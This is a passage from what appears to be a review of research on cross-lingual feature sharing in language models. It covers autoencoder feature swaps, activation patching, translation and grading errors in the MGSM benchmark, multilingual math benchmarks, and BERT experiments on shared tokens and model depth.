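| Qwen3 1.7B | 16–26 | 11, rising to 62 | 151 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21–34 | about 15, rising to 51 | 202 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11–27 | 4–6 | 60 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–20 | 1–17 | 63 |

Gemma, Llama and Phi have similar numbers of parameters, so size does not explain the differences between them. To find out whether the shared features were interchangeable, the researchers used the following procedure on, for example, a French and an English solution to the same problem:

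1. Take the internal states at the same number of tokens before the end of each solution.
2. Convert both states into features and find those active in both.
3. Give these features their English strengths in the French state, and leave all other features as they are.
4. Convert the result back into a state, restore whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, and let the remaining layers run.
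5. Measure how much the probabilities for the next token change at the end of the reasoning, and divide by the number of swapped features.

The last step uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. A low value per feature means that swapping these features between languages has little effect on the output.

Swapping the shared features between languages often changed the model's output even when the languages shared most of their active features. At layer 15 of Gemma, they shared 96.5 per cent, and the swap changed the most probable next token in 63 per cent of cases. At layer 11 of Llama, they shared 5.7 per cent, and the swap changed the next token in only 9 per cent. The difference partly reflects the number of features swapped, about 124 in Gemma and 7 in Llama. The proportion shared also ignores how strong each feature is. A feature counts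 as shared if it is active in both languages, even if it is three times as strong in one, and later layers may respond to that difference.

The researchers then trained a second kind of autoencoder to give similar features to all states from the same problem, whatever the language. This raised the CKA between languages at nearly every layer. Swapping features became less disruptive at all 25 layers examined in the two Qwen models, but at only 7 of 17 in Llama, 7 of 20 in Phi and none of 16 in Gemma.

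In Llama, the new autoencoder raised CKA by as much as 0.67, yet swaps became more disruptive at most of the middle layers. This can happen because the autoencoder changed only how the language model's states were described, not the model itself. It could make the French and English descriptions more alike by choosing features that identify the problem, but nothing in its training required later layers to treat those features the same way in both languages.

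In most of the conditions tested, swapping in features from a different problem disrupted the output more than swapping in features from the same problem, so the features carried some information about the problem. But at layer 21 of Gemma, with the original autoencoder, the swap from a different problem was slightly less disruptive. Much of the sharing in Gemma may therefore involve features that are active in almost any solution.

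The features may also be more interchangeable than the swaps suggest. The Russian and English solutions differ in length, so fifty tokens before the end, the Russian one may be at a multiplication step while the English one is already at an addition step. Exchanging features between different steps would disrupt the output even if both languages solved each step the same way.

The study included a problem only if the model solved it in all six languages. This makes the solutions comparable, but it excludes cases where the model failed to use the shared computation in some language. It also leaves a different set of problems for each model, ranging from 202 of the 250 for Qwen3 4B to 60 for Llama. Because of this selection rule, Llama's low level of sharing cannot come from problems it failed to solve in one of the languages.

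### Strengthening reasoning features in weaker languages

A model might have the right features for a problem but activate them too weakly in some languages. Song, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026). They tried to transfer the use of reasoning features from English or Spanish to Thai, Korean, Vietnamese and Swahili at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

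They began with problems that a model solved in English but not, for example, in Korean. At each token of the two solutions, they noted the most active feature, and kept the features that appeared in the English solutions but never in the Korean ones. They discarded the most frequent half, which often reflected general habits of writing, and the rarest tenth. For each remaining feature, they calculated how much stronger it was on average in correct English solutions than in correct Korean ones. While the model wrote its Korean solution, they added these differences to its state at every token:

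added vector = *α* × sum over the selected features of (average strength in English − average strength in Korean) × feature direction

The number *α* sets the strength of the change. The table shows the results on MGSM with English as the source.

| Language | Gemma, before | Gemma, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 78.4 | 82.4 | 80.4 | 82.0 |
| Korean | 76.4 | 78.4 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
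| Swahili | 75.6 | 79.2 | 15.2 | 19.6 |

Gemma solved 89.6 per cent of the problems in English, so the change closed between 15 and 36 per cent of the gap with English. Qwen's accuracy in Swahili rose by 4.4 points but remained 75 points below its accuracy in English. The models mostly kept writing in the original language, so the gains do not generally come from switching to English.

The features look fairly general. Of the 28 that Song and colleagues selected for English and Korean, 25 were active in both languages. Some responded to ideas such as quantity, totals and equality. Activations were typically weaker in Korean, and one feature peaked at 63.6 in English but 28.0 in Korean. This difference in strength may explain why some of the swaps in Gemma were so disruptive.

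The control experiments give mixed support. On MATH500, a set of harder problems, the selected features raised Gemma's Vietnamese score from 48.2 to 51.8 per cent, but random features raised it slightly more, to 52.3. In Korean, the selected features raised the score from 49.2 to 52.4 per cent, while random features lowered it to 46.8. Suppressing the selected features while Gemma worked in English lowered its score by 2.9 to 6.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 points for random features.

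Most of the gains are also small. The two-point gain in Korean on MGSM is five of 250 problems. The researchers selected the features partly using correct and incorrect answers from the same benchmarks. The suppression results make it likely that the features contribute to reasoning in English, but the evidence that strengthening them repairs reasoning in other languages is weaker.

### The depth of the shared machinery

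Most of the evidence about computation is against the narrow version of Chen and colleagues' conclusion, that languages share most in the first few layers. Hu and colleagues compared states and active neurons across languages at every layer of LLaMA 2 7B, one of the sizes Chen and colleagues tested. Both were much more similar across languages for reasoning questions than for factual questions, and the difference was clearest in layers 6 to 25 of 32. If the first five layers held the shared machinery for reasoning, the difference should have been at least as clear there.

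Shomali and colleagues also found low overlap between mathematics-related weights in the first layers, which supports the same conclusion. So do the features in Phi, the only one of the five models with an autoencoder near the input. Two languages shared 1.3 per cent of their active features at layer 1, about 15 per cent at layer 4 and about 16 per cent at layer 20. But Phi also comes closest to fitting an early account in one respect, because its CKA between languages peaked at layer 9, about 31 per cent of the way through the model, compared with 88 to 100 per cent in the other four.

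The researchers measured CKA for this comparison at the last token before the answer, where a model is about to write the same number in every language. That alone could make the states in the upper layers more alike, so the late peaks don't necessarily mean that those layers do the shared reasoning.

Kim and colleagues provide evidence from the largest models. They copied feed-forward outputs at the last token of a question from one language to another, one layer at a time. Copying had almost no effect in the early layers and much more after about layer 60 of 80, and this pattern was nearly the same for every pair of languages. When they copied attention outputs instead, the pattern differed between pairs.

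Like Qian and Scherrer's patches, these copies were made at the last token, so they could not reveal earlier computation at other words. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models identify the intermediate fact, such as Laver's country, in early layers and begin the second step much later. So some steps of a solution can happen in early layers, and languages may share them.

The evidence against the broader version of the early account, in which sharing is greatest somewhere in the lower half of the layers, is less conclusive. Hu and colleagues found the clearest difference in layers 6 to 25 of LLaMA 2 7B, and layers 6 to 16 are in the lower half. Song and colleagues changed only one layer in each model, about halfway through Gemma and 70 per cent of the way through Qwen, so their gains cannot show whether an earlier layer would have worked better. But layers 17 to 25 of LLaMA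 2 are in the upper half, and training Llama 3.1 on mathematics in English improved its performance in Swahili mainly through changes in its upper half. An account that places all the shared computation in the lower half does not explain either result.

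## How large is the gap between languages, and at what depth does it arise?

If languages share much of the computation behind a solution, a model that solves a problem in English should usually solve it in Swahili too. Early models often failed to do so. The strongest models have since almost closed the gap between languages on school mathematics, but smaller ones still do much worse in languages such as Swahili, and most of their errors in those languages seem to come from misreading the question.

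The size of the gap also depends on which parts of a test are in the other language:

| In the other language | What can lower the score |
|---|---|
| The question | Misreading it |
| The question and the written steps | Misreading the question, or reasoning and writing less well in that language |
| The correct option only, as in xMPS | A preference for English text |
| The question and every option | Misreading any part of the text |

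MGSM allows the first two comparisons, because experimenters can choose the language of the steps separately from that of the question. *Language Models Are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* reports such a comparison for PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2022. These are the percentages of problems they solved in Swahili:

| Set-up | GPT-3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| No written steps | 8.8 | 15.6 |
| Steps in Swahili | 11.2 | 35.2 |
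| Steps in English | 20.8 | 44.4 |
| Question machine-translated into English, steps in English | 37.6 | 51.2 |
| Original English question, steps in English | 53.6 | 62.4 |

On the Swahili problems, writing the reasoning steps in English raised PaLM's score by 9.2 points, and translating the question into English added another 6.8. PaLM therefore lost accuracy both in reading Swahili and in reasoning or writing in it. GPT-3 gained 16.8 points from the translated question, so reading was the larger problem for it. Neither model reached its English score, presumably because the problems had been translated twice, into Swahili by hand and back into English by machine.

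### Mistranslated questions and misread answers

By late 2025, GPT-5 solved 97.6 per cent of the MGSM problems in English and 95.2 per cent in Swahili, but only 80.0 per cent in French. A shortage of training text could hardly explain the lower French score. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) traced most of the difference to the test itself.

Professional translators made errors in some of the questions. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German version asks how many are. In another German problem, an orange costs "5 times less" than a watermelon instead of 5 less. Other errors did little harm. Most models solved a problem in which Tuesday had become Thursday, because the intended meaning could be inferred. The English originals had faults too, and Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250. In one, Adrien's salary was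 30 per cent higher than Lylah's, but the official answer assumes Lylah's is 30 per cent lower than Adrien's.

A widely used grading script caused further errors. It deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. A better script raised GPT-5's French score by 10 points, and correcting the questions added 8.4. The old script also failed on Bengali numerals, which Google's Gemma 3 27B often wrote. The new script raised that model's Bengali score from 45.2 to 86.4 per cent, and correcting the questions raised it to 91.2.

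The table shows scores before and after both corrections.

| Model | English | French | Japanese | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 91.2 → 100.0 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 92.4 → 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 → 99.6 | 82.4 → 98.8 | 92.0 → 100.0 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 92.8 → 99.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100.0 | 90.8 → 99.2 | 93.2 → 98.4 | 93.6 → 98.4 |
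| gpt-oss-20b | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 86.8 → 95.2 | 75.6 → 81.2 | 88.4 → 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.4 → 97.2 | 79.2 → 93.2 | 81.2 → 87.6 | 81.2 → 85.2 | 83.2 → 90.4 |

In the three strongest models, the best and worst of the eleven languages now differ by two points or less, which is at most five problems. In the two smaller models, Swahili remains 12 to 18 points behind English.

The correction method probably makes the gap in the strongest models look a little too small. Peter and colleagues looked for errors in questions that most strong models failed. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate these questions again, and repeated the process or reworded the question until models could solve it. This could have replaced some correct but difficult translations with easier ones. Still, the examples they give are plainly errors, and the grading faults had nothing to do with the models' ability.

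These faults matter more for any comparison of French or Japanese with English than for experiments that compare a model with itself in one language, such as layer swapping. In those experiments, the same faulty questions lower the model's score both before and after the change.

### Tests with more languages

*mmPISA-bench* (Sapenov and Savelka, 2026) avoids much of the translation problem by using 25 multiple-choice questions from PISA, an international test of 15-year-old students. PISA provides official translations, which its staff check closely, and the benchmark covers 43 languages. Eleven questions are on mathematics and the rest are on reading. Everything except the instructions on answer format is in the language being tested.

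At their highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 96.6 per cent and GPT-5.1 averaged 95.7. Claude's scores ranged from 88.0 in Greek to 100 in seven languages, including English, Georgian and Turkish. GPT's ranged from 90.4 in Bulgarian, Greek and Spanish to 100 in German. There are so few questions that a model's score drops four points for each one it always gets wrong, so these ranges amount to about three questions.

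The ranking of the languages also looks largely accidental. GPT-5.1 did better in Georgian than in Spanish, and with reasoning switched off, its English score was below its average for all languages. Models did not consistently do well at mathematics and reading in the same languages; the correlation between the two was 0.21 for Claude and −0.32 for GPT. Machine translations of the questions gave slightly higher scores than the official ones. However, most of the 43 languages are national languages with plenty of written material, and they do not include Swahili or Telugu.

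Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAMATH*, tested 27 models in 18 languages that other mathematics tests mostly leave out, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. They started from PolyMath, a set of 500 problems at four levels from school exercises to olympiad questions, and had native speakers correct draft translations. Their overall score gives each level twice the weight of the one below:

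score = (*a*<sub>1</sub> + 2*a*<sub>2</sub> + 4*a*<sub>3</sub> + 8*a*<sub>4</sub>) / 15

*a*<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the easiest level and *a*<sub>4</sub> is accuracy on the hardest. A model with accuracies of 80, 40, 20 and 10 per cent, from the easiest level to the hardest, scores 21.3.

Scores in the new languages averaged 2.15 points below those in four high-resource languages. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish and 4.86 in Chuvash and Amharic. Languages with more digital resources generally ranked higher (rank correlation 0.65). GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more stable across languages than the small models.

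These gaps would probably be larger if the scores were higher. Hämmerl and colleagues limited responses to 2,000 tokens, and many models had not finished by then in any language. Amharic and Odia also take many more tokens than English for the same problem, so a model that reasons in one of them reaches the limit sooner.

### Mathematics training in English

Developers train models for mathematics largely on English solutions. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects performance in other languages. They trained two Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-Math-7B on worked solutions, mostly in English, and tested them on 100 competition problems in English and eight other languages. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

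Scores rose in all eight languages in all three models. The largest rise was in Icelandic, from 23 to 72 per cent in Qwen3-8B. But the four stronger languages (Chinese, Spanish, Swedish and Arabic) stayed ahead of the four weaker ones (Icelandic, Tamil, Urdu and Swahili) at every stage of training, by 3 to 18 points. In the versions the developers released, Swahili was 10 to 24 points behind the next-worst language. Li and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from the original training text, since later mathematics training did not remove it.

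Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, narrowed the gap by training a model on problems in a second language. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on 1,000 English problems, then tested it on harder school mathematics in eleven languages, requiring it to reason in the language of the question. It scored 27.46 points higher in English than its average in the other languages. Adding Russian versions of the same problems to the training reduced the difference to 22.58 points. The average for the low-resource languages rose from 29.53 to 36.27 per cent, although this training included none of them.

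The amount of training data does not explain this. Training on twice as many English problems gave an average of 55.8 per cent over all languages, compared with 57.9 per cent for training on English and Russian. Translations of the same problems also worked better than different problems in each language. This may be because translated pairs teach the model to treat the two versions alike, which then helps in other languages.

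Yang and colleagues also report a transfer index, which divides the relative gain in a new language by the relative gain in the training language. It can mislead when the model is weak in the new language. Suppose accuracy rises from 50 to 60 per cent in English, the training language (a relative gain of 20 per cent), and from 5 to 8 per cent in Swahili (a gain of 60 per cent). The index is 3, which suggests excellent transfer, but the gap between the languages has grown from 45 to 52 percentage points. The researchers therefore read the index alongside accuracy.

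### Questions that the model misreads

An error on a Swahili question could arise near the input, in the middle layers or near the output. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, looked for the source of such errors in models that write long chains of reasoning, mostly in English, before answering in the language of the question. In one example, Qwen3-4B was given a Swahili problem about oranges, wrote "This is confusing" and then left out the condition that one orange was bad.

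To remove errors in reading the question, the researchers began the model's reasoning with a sentence introducing its understanding of the question, followed by the original English text. To remove errors in writing the final response, they took the answer from the reasoning instead. The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the easiest level of PolyMath.

| Language | Unchanged | Answer taken from reasoning | English text supplied | Both changes |
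|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5 | 96.0 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| German | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 70.9 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| Swahili | 29.3 | 31.7 | 88.0 | 90.1 |

Because the two changes may interact, Kang and colleagues averaged the effect of each one with and without the other. For Swahili, this gives:

contribution of reading = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] ≈ 58.6 points

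Reading accounts for 87 per cent of the 67.2-point gap with English, and the final response for about 3 per cent. Kang and colleagues attribute the remaining 10 per cent to reasoning, though that share could include anything the two changes failed to correct. On a much harder level, supplying the English text raised the Swahili score from 28.8 to 50.4 per cent, close to the English score of 53.9.

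Supplying the original English would also correct any mistranslation in a question, and this level of PolyMath shares questions with MGSM. But when GPT-4.1 translated the Swahili questions into English along with their errors, accuracy still reached 85.3 per cent. Nearly all of the Swahili gap must therefore come from the model's difficulty reading Swahili. In German, where the gap is only 8.5 points and the English text closes little of it, faulty questions may explain a larger share.

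Hämmerl and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. Translating the problems back into a high-resource language, or telling the models to reason in English, helped most of their models only a little. Translation ability correlated with mathematics scores at 0.45, compared with 0.95 in Kang and colleagues' study. Differences in method could explain much of the conflict. Kang and colleagues compared each language with the model's best one, which removes differences in general mathematical ability, and gave their models up to 32,768 tokens to finish. Hämmerl and colleagues translated the problems automatically, and their annotators had found that automatic translation often damages formulas.

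The experiment with supplied text cannot show at which layer reading fails, because the model runs all its layers for every word it writes when restating a Swahili question in English. The failure could come from words split into many fragments, words the model never learned, or an inability to connect known words with the shared features in the middle layers. Sapenov and Savelka found that models were somewhat less accurate in languages that cost more to process, which might suggest a problem with fragments. But that cost also includes the model's own reasoning, which may get longer because a question is hard.

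### Misalignment in the middle layers

*MEXA* showed that models do better in languages whose sentences they align well with English. In *Can you map it to English?*, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether models also do better on individual questions that they align well with English. They tested three models with about eight billion parameters on reading comprehension, story endings and common sense in 24 languages other than English.

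Their main measure is the Discriminative Alignment Index. Suppose a story begins "I am a cat" and the model must choose between the endings "Meow!" and "Woof!". The researchers take a layer's vector for the story with each ending, in English and in French, and compare them by cosine. The index is 1 if both of these conditions hold, and 0 otherwise:

- cosine(English meow, French meow) is higher than the cosine of either mismatched pair
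- cosine(English woof, French woof) is higher than the cosine of either mismatched pair

A layer can easily pass by luck because there are only two endings. A stricter version also requires each matching pair to be more similar than the two endings are to each other within one language. At layer 14, 92.9 per cent of the Hindi stories passed the first version, but only 64.9 per cent passed the stricter one.

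Ravisankar and colleagues then compared alignment, at the layer where it was highest, between questions that a model answered correctly in both languages and those it answered correctly only in English. In Llama 3.1 8B, alignment was more common among the questions answered correctly in both languages in 30 of 33 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight. Alignment is a weak guide to whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

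Activation patching gave stronger evidence. The researchers took 148 reading questions that Llama answered correctly in English but not in Italian, and copied states from the English run into the Italian one. At the second-last token, patching the first 13 layers changed few answers, but patching layer 14 of 32 corrected 68.9 per cent of them. A patch from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter corrected about 28 per cent, perhaps by passing on the letter or by disturbing a wrong answer. The remaining 41.2 points, about three fifths of the corrections, depended on the content of the question. Patching this token in the last few layers had little effect, because the model had already computed its answer by then.

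This shows that a correct state in the middle layers is enough to repair many answers, but the failure may begin earlier. If the model encodes an Italian word incorrectly at layer 3, its state at layer 14 will be wrong too, and the English patch will correct that state without showing where the error began. These patches, like Qian and Scherrer's, cover only the end of the prompt.

None of these tests involves mathematics, where the link with alignment is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that on MGSM, states close to the English ones did not guarantee a correct answer. A model can represent a word problem well and still make a mistake in a late calculation.

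### Answers lost near the output

A model may also find the answer and then fail to express it. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, proposed that this explains much of the poor text that models write in low-resource languages. They asked Aya 23 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, which gave 108 language pairs. With early readout, they checked whether any of the layers shortly before the last gave the right word in any language other than the source. If so, they counted the model as having found the concept. They then calculated how much of the failure came from the last step:

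translation share = sum over all words of (found at an earlier layer − correct at the end) / number of words wrong at the end

Each term in the brackets is either 1 or 0. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 words wrong but had found the concept for 45 of those 60. It had also found the concept for all 40 words it got right. The translation share is then 45/60, or 0.75.

The share was above half for 65 per cent of language pairs in Aya and 78 per cent in Llama. It reached 91.1 per cent when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. The output language typically became dominant in about the last four layers. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model found the concept about as often as the smaller one on the four pairs tested, but was better at producing the final word.

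Telugu was an exception as a source language. Aya found the concept for only 25.3 per cent of Telugu words, compared with 84.6 per cent of Spanish ones, and the translation share fell to 17.5 per cent. Aya was not trained to support Telugu and seems to have failed mainly at reading it.

The measure probably overstates how often the model had found the answer, because a match at any of several layers and in any of dozens of languages is enough. The accepted translations came from Google Translate and may lack some correct words in smaller languages, in which case a correct output would be counted as a lost answer. The output language also affects the earlier layers, so the last step is not completely separate from the rest. When Aya translated from Spanish, it found the concept 32.9 percentage points more often if the target was English than if it was Amharic.

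### Which of these failures affects mathematics

The final answer to a word problem is usually a numeral, which a model can write the same way in most languages, so output failure should matter little. Consistent with this, Kang and colleagues found that taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response left Qwen3-4B's average over ten languages at 81.1 per cent. The main exceptions are local number formats and numerals, as in French and Bengali, but the grading script caused those errors.

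Output may matter more when the model has to write its steps in a weaker language, such as Swahili. It then has to find the right words at every step, and it continues from what it has written, even if a step is badly worded. This may partly explain why PaLM did better in Swahili with English steps, and why Lasbordes and colleagues' models scored a few points higher when they reasoned in English. Human judges in Hämmerl and colleagues' study also found reasoning less coherent in the less-resourced languages. Bafna and colleagues tested only single words, so it is unclear how many errors in long solutions begin this way.

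Misreading explains much more of the gap in the weakest languages, at least in small models that reason in English. This failure appears to occur between the input and the middle layers, because a correct English state at about layer 14 of 32 can repair an answer in reading comprehension. In Salim and colleagues' experiment with Javanese, training the layers nearest the input improved translation out of that language, which suggests that at least part of the problem lies in those layers. A model can therefore have a shared representation in its middle layers and still fail in Swahili because its lower layers do not convert the question into that representation correctly.

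## Why would shared features form in the earlier part of a network?

A language model is trained to predict the next token, mostly in texts that each use only one language, so it gets no direct reward for representing French and English alike. If its lower layers still convert languages into a common form, something about the network or the text must make that useful. The four main explanations lead to different predictions about which layers should share the most.

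One reason is reuse. Later layers can apply the same computation to every language only if earlier layers have already converted the languages to a common form. If French and English reach that form at layer 8 of 32, the layers above can subtract 35 from 74 with the same weights in both, and English training texts that improve those weights also improve them for French. If the languages reach it only at layer 20, far fewer layers benefit. Reuse should therefore favor converting them as early as the network can. Sharing should rise through the lower layers and be high wherever the model does the computation that the languages have in common.

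The need to predict the next token shapes the network's final layers. After "32", the model has to output "chocolats" in French and "chocolates" in English, so its final states must differ. The two languages should therefore share fewer features in these layers, except where both need the same next token, such as a numeral.

Shared tokens could produce shared features at the very bottom of the network. English and French texts have many tokens in common, such as numerals and "Paris", and the model gives each the same initial vector in both languages. If this explanation is right, sharing should be greatest at the first layer, occur mainly between languages with the same script, and largely disappear between languages with no tokens in common.

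The last explanation is that a network with limited capacity can save space by storing one procedure for subtraction instead of five. If so, models that are small relative to their training text should share more than large ones, and sharing should increase as training fills the available capacity. But saving space alone gives no reason to expect sharing at any particular layer.

### Models trained with 90 per cent English, 20 per cent or none

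The most direct evidence about depth comes from *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, for which Harrasse and colleagues trained their own models. Four had 12 layers and 178 million parameters. Their training text was 90, 70, 50 or 20 per cent English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Another 12-layer model was trained on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. Another four models had only 4 layers and were trained on simple translated stories. The vocabulary was built from equal amounts of text in all five languages, so the models trained on more English did not also get a vocabulary better suited to it.

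Instead of a sparse autoencoder, the researchers used a *transcoder*, which reads the input to a layer's feed-forward step and predicts the output, so its features describe what the step computes. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, each feature reads at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer and every later one:

features at layer *j* = ReLU(encoder<sub>*j*</sub> × input to the feed-forward step + bias)

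predicted output at layer *k* = sum over all layers *j* up to *k* of (decoder<sub>*j*→*k*</sub> × features at layer *j*) + bias

One feature can contribute to many later layers, so it counts only towards the layer it takes its input from, unlike in autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Shared features in the middle layers are therefore more likely to originate there.

For each feature, Harrasse and colleagues took the 100 short sequences that activated it most and measured how evenly they were spread across languages with an entropy score from 0 to 1. They then averaged the scores at each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this U-shaped, although the curve is an upside-down U. In the model trained without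 English, the average peaked at layers 5 and 6, counting from 0, about halfway through the network. Languages can therefore share a middle stage without English or any other dominant language.

The 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer. The researchers suggest that a model needs a minimum size for the pattern to emerge. A more specific explanation, based on reuse, is that four layers leave little room to convert a language into a common form, work on that form and convert it back. But these models also had fewer parameters and simpler training text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

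The low scores in the early layers depend partly on the method. When the researchers used a sample of four million tokens instead of each feature's top 100 sequences, the scores were higher, especially in the earliest layers. Many features there respond to a single token but also fire on unrelated tokens in other languages. This accidental activity could make early layers look more multilingual than they are, and may have contributed to the high sharing that the autoencoder study of Gemma 2 2B found at layer 5. The fall in the upper layers may also look steeper than it is. The weighting favours frequent features, and most of the very frequent ones are language-specific, so the upper layers could still contain many rarer shared features.

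The paper reports that 77 to 84 per cent of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and cites the rise in this share with more English text as a sign that languages converge on English. These figures are hard to accept because a feature counts as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly in half between them.

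### Why sharing ends before the output

Harrasse and colleagues also traced which features led to the model's predictions. They estimated how strongly each feature affects every later one and kept the features that accounted for 80 per cent of the effect on the output. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers contained groups of features active in several languages, while the groups in the early and late layers were mostly language-specific. The French sentence "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup") needs a preposition next, and most of the features that led to it were specific to French. Shared features are less useful when the next word depends mainly on the grammar of one language.

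In the last layers, a few features were active on 50 to 100 per cent of the tokens in a language. Setting one language's features to zero and adding another's made words in the second language much more probable, but making the right word the top prediction usually required further changes. This supports the output pressure explanation, as do Qian and Scherrer's patching experiments, in which the output language was determined late. The study of geometry-invariant autoencoders found late peaks in similarity, which fit the exception for identical tokens because the models were about to write the same numeral in every language.

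However, output pressure does not fix the peak exactly in the middle. In *Alignment without Transfer*, 16-layer models matched English sentences with their translations better towards the later layers, with a drop only at the last one. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because matching can work well even when a state contains strong language-specific features. But they show that where the shared region ends depends on the measure.

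### Removing the tokens that languages have in common

Researchers tested the role of shared tokens mainly on small versions of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) created "Fake-English" by adding a large constant to the code of every character in English Wikipedia. This preserved the grammar and word frequencies but left the text with no characters in common with other languages. The researchers trained each model on a pair of languages, taught it in English or Fake-English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on the same task in the other language of the pair.

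Removing the shared tokens lowered accuracy from 72.3 to 70.9 per cent in Spanish, from 66.4 to 65.7 in Russian and from 60.1 to 59.6 in Hindi. The largest loss was only 1.4 points, in Spanish, whose spelling is the closest of the three to English. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) found a similarly small average loss of 1.1 points for French, Russian and Chinese on the same task.

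Structure mattered more. When K and colleagues shuffled the words of both training languages, accuracy in Hindi fell from 59.6 to 43.1 per cent. When they used Hindi text that kept only the frequency of each word, accuracy fell to 36.3 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

These results measure performance on a finished task, so they don't show what happens in the first layer. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, looked inside the network. They trained a very small 12-layer BERT on an easy-to-read New Testament in English and in their own version of Fake-English, which they made by shifting the token numbers. They then tested how often the nearest vector in the other language was the correct translation. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, where layer 0 is the vector before any transformer layer has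 changed it.

| Training text and what the researchers matched | Layer 0 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verses in both languages, words | 88 | 79 |
| Same verses in both languages, sentences | 16 | 97 |
| Different verses in each language, words | 28 | 15 |
| Different verses in each language, sentences | 6 | 50 |

Words matched best before the first layer, although the languages had no ordinary tokens in common. Sentences matched far better at layer 8. Similar patterns of use can therefore bring the vectors for two words together before the first layer, but the model can represent the meaning of a sentence only after attention has combined its words. Results for real languages agree, with colour names most alike in early layers and whole sentences most alike in the middle. But the languages in this experiment had identical grammar, and matching was much worse when they did not also have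 the same verses.

Harrasse and colleagues sometimes found alignment in the first layer too. When a word and its translation were each a clean token, the first attention and feed-forward steps already linked them. So an early layer can hold shared features, but only for words that the tokenizer leaves more or less whole.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues also found the highest similarity in the first few layers, this time for sentences. However, they measured similarity with CKA and found the same pattern between models trained separately on different languages, so the peak does not necessarily mean that a single model uses the same features for both languages.

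### How much depth sharing needs

If reuse explains the middle peak, a model needs enough layers both to convert languages into a common form and to use that form. K and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the parameter count close to 136 million. They trained each model on Fake-English and Russian, which share no characters, and then taught it to judge sentence pairs in Fake-English.

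| Layers | Fake-English accuracy | Russian accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.6 | 45.0 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 76.9 | 59.0 | 17.9 |
| 12 | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| 24 | 78.9 | 67.6 | 11.3 |

Going from 12 to 24 layers raised the Russian score by 1.9 points but did not improve the Fake-English score. The extra depth therefore helped transfer between the languages without making the model better at the task. Even a model with a single layer did better than chance in Russian, so some sharing does not need depth.

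Wu, Conneau and colleagues tested reuse more directly by giving each language its own copy of the lower layers in an 8-layer model. When they taught the model a task in English, they trained only the shared layers. The table shows how many points the average score in French, Russian and Chinese changed compared with a model whose layers were all shared.

| What each language had separately | Sentence pairs | Recognising names | Parsing |
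|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–3 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −2.8 |
| Layers 1–6 | −22.6 | −38.7 | −17.8 |

Even when each language had its own three lower layers, those layers produced outputs that the five shared upper layers could use. The lower weights for English and Chinese were different from the start, so little would have made their outputs match except that the same layers processed them next, which is good evidence for reuse. With only two shared layers, transfer largely broke down, perhaps because two layers were too few to make the lower layers' outputs match.

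If reuse is the reason, the meeting point should also move down during training, since a lower one benefits more layers. *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) followed the training of a copy of XLM-R, another multilingual model that fills in missing words. The average layer at which information useful across languages was available moved down by 1.0 to 1.7 layers, depending on the task. But information within each language moved down too, so this is weak evidence for reuse in particular. Throughout training, layers 0 to 4 often remained much worse at transfer than the middle and final layers.

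### Putting words back together

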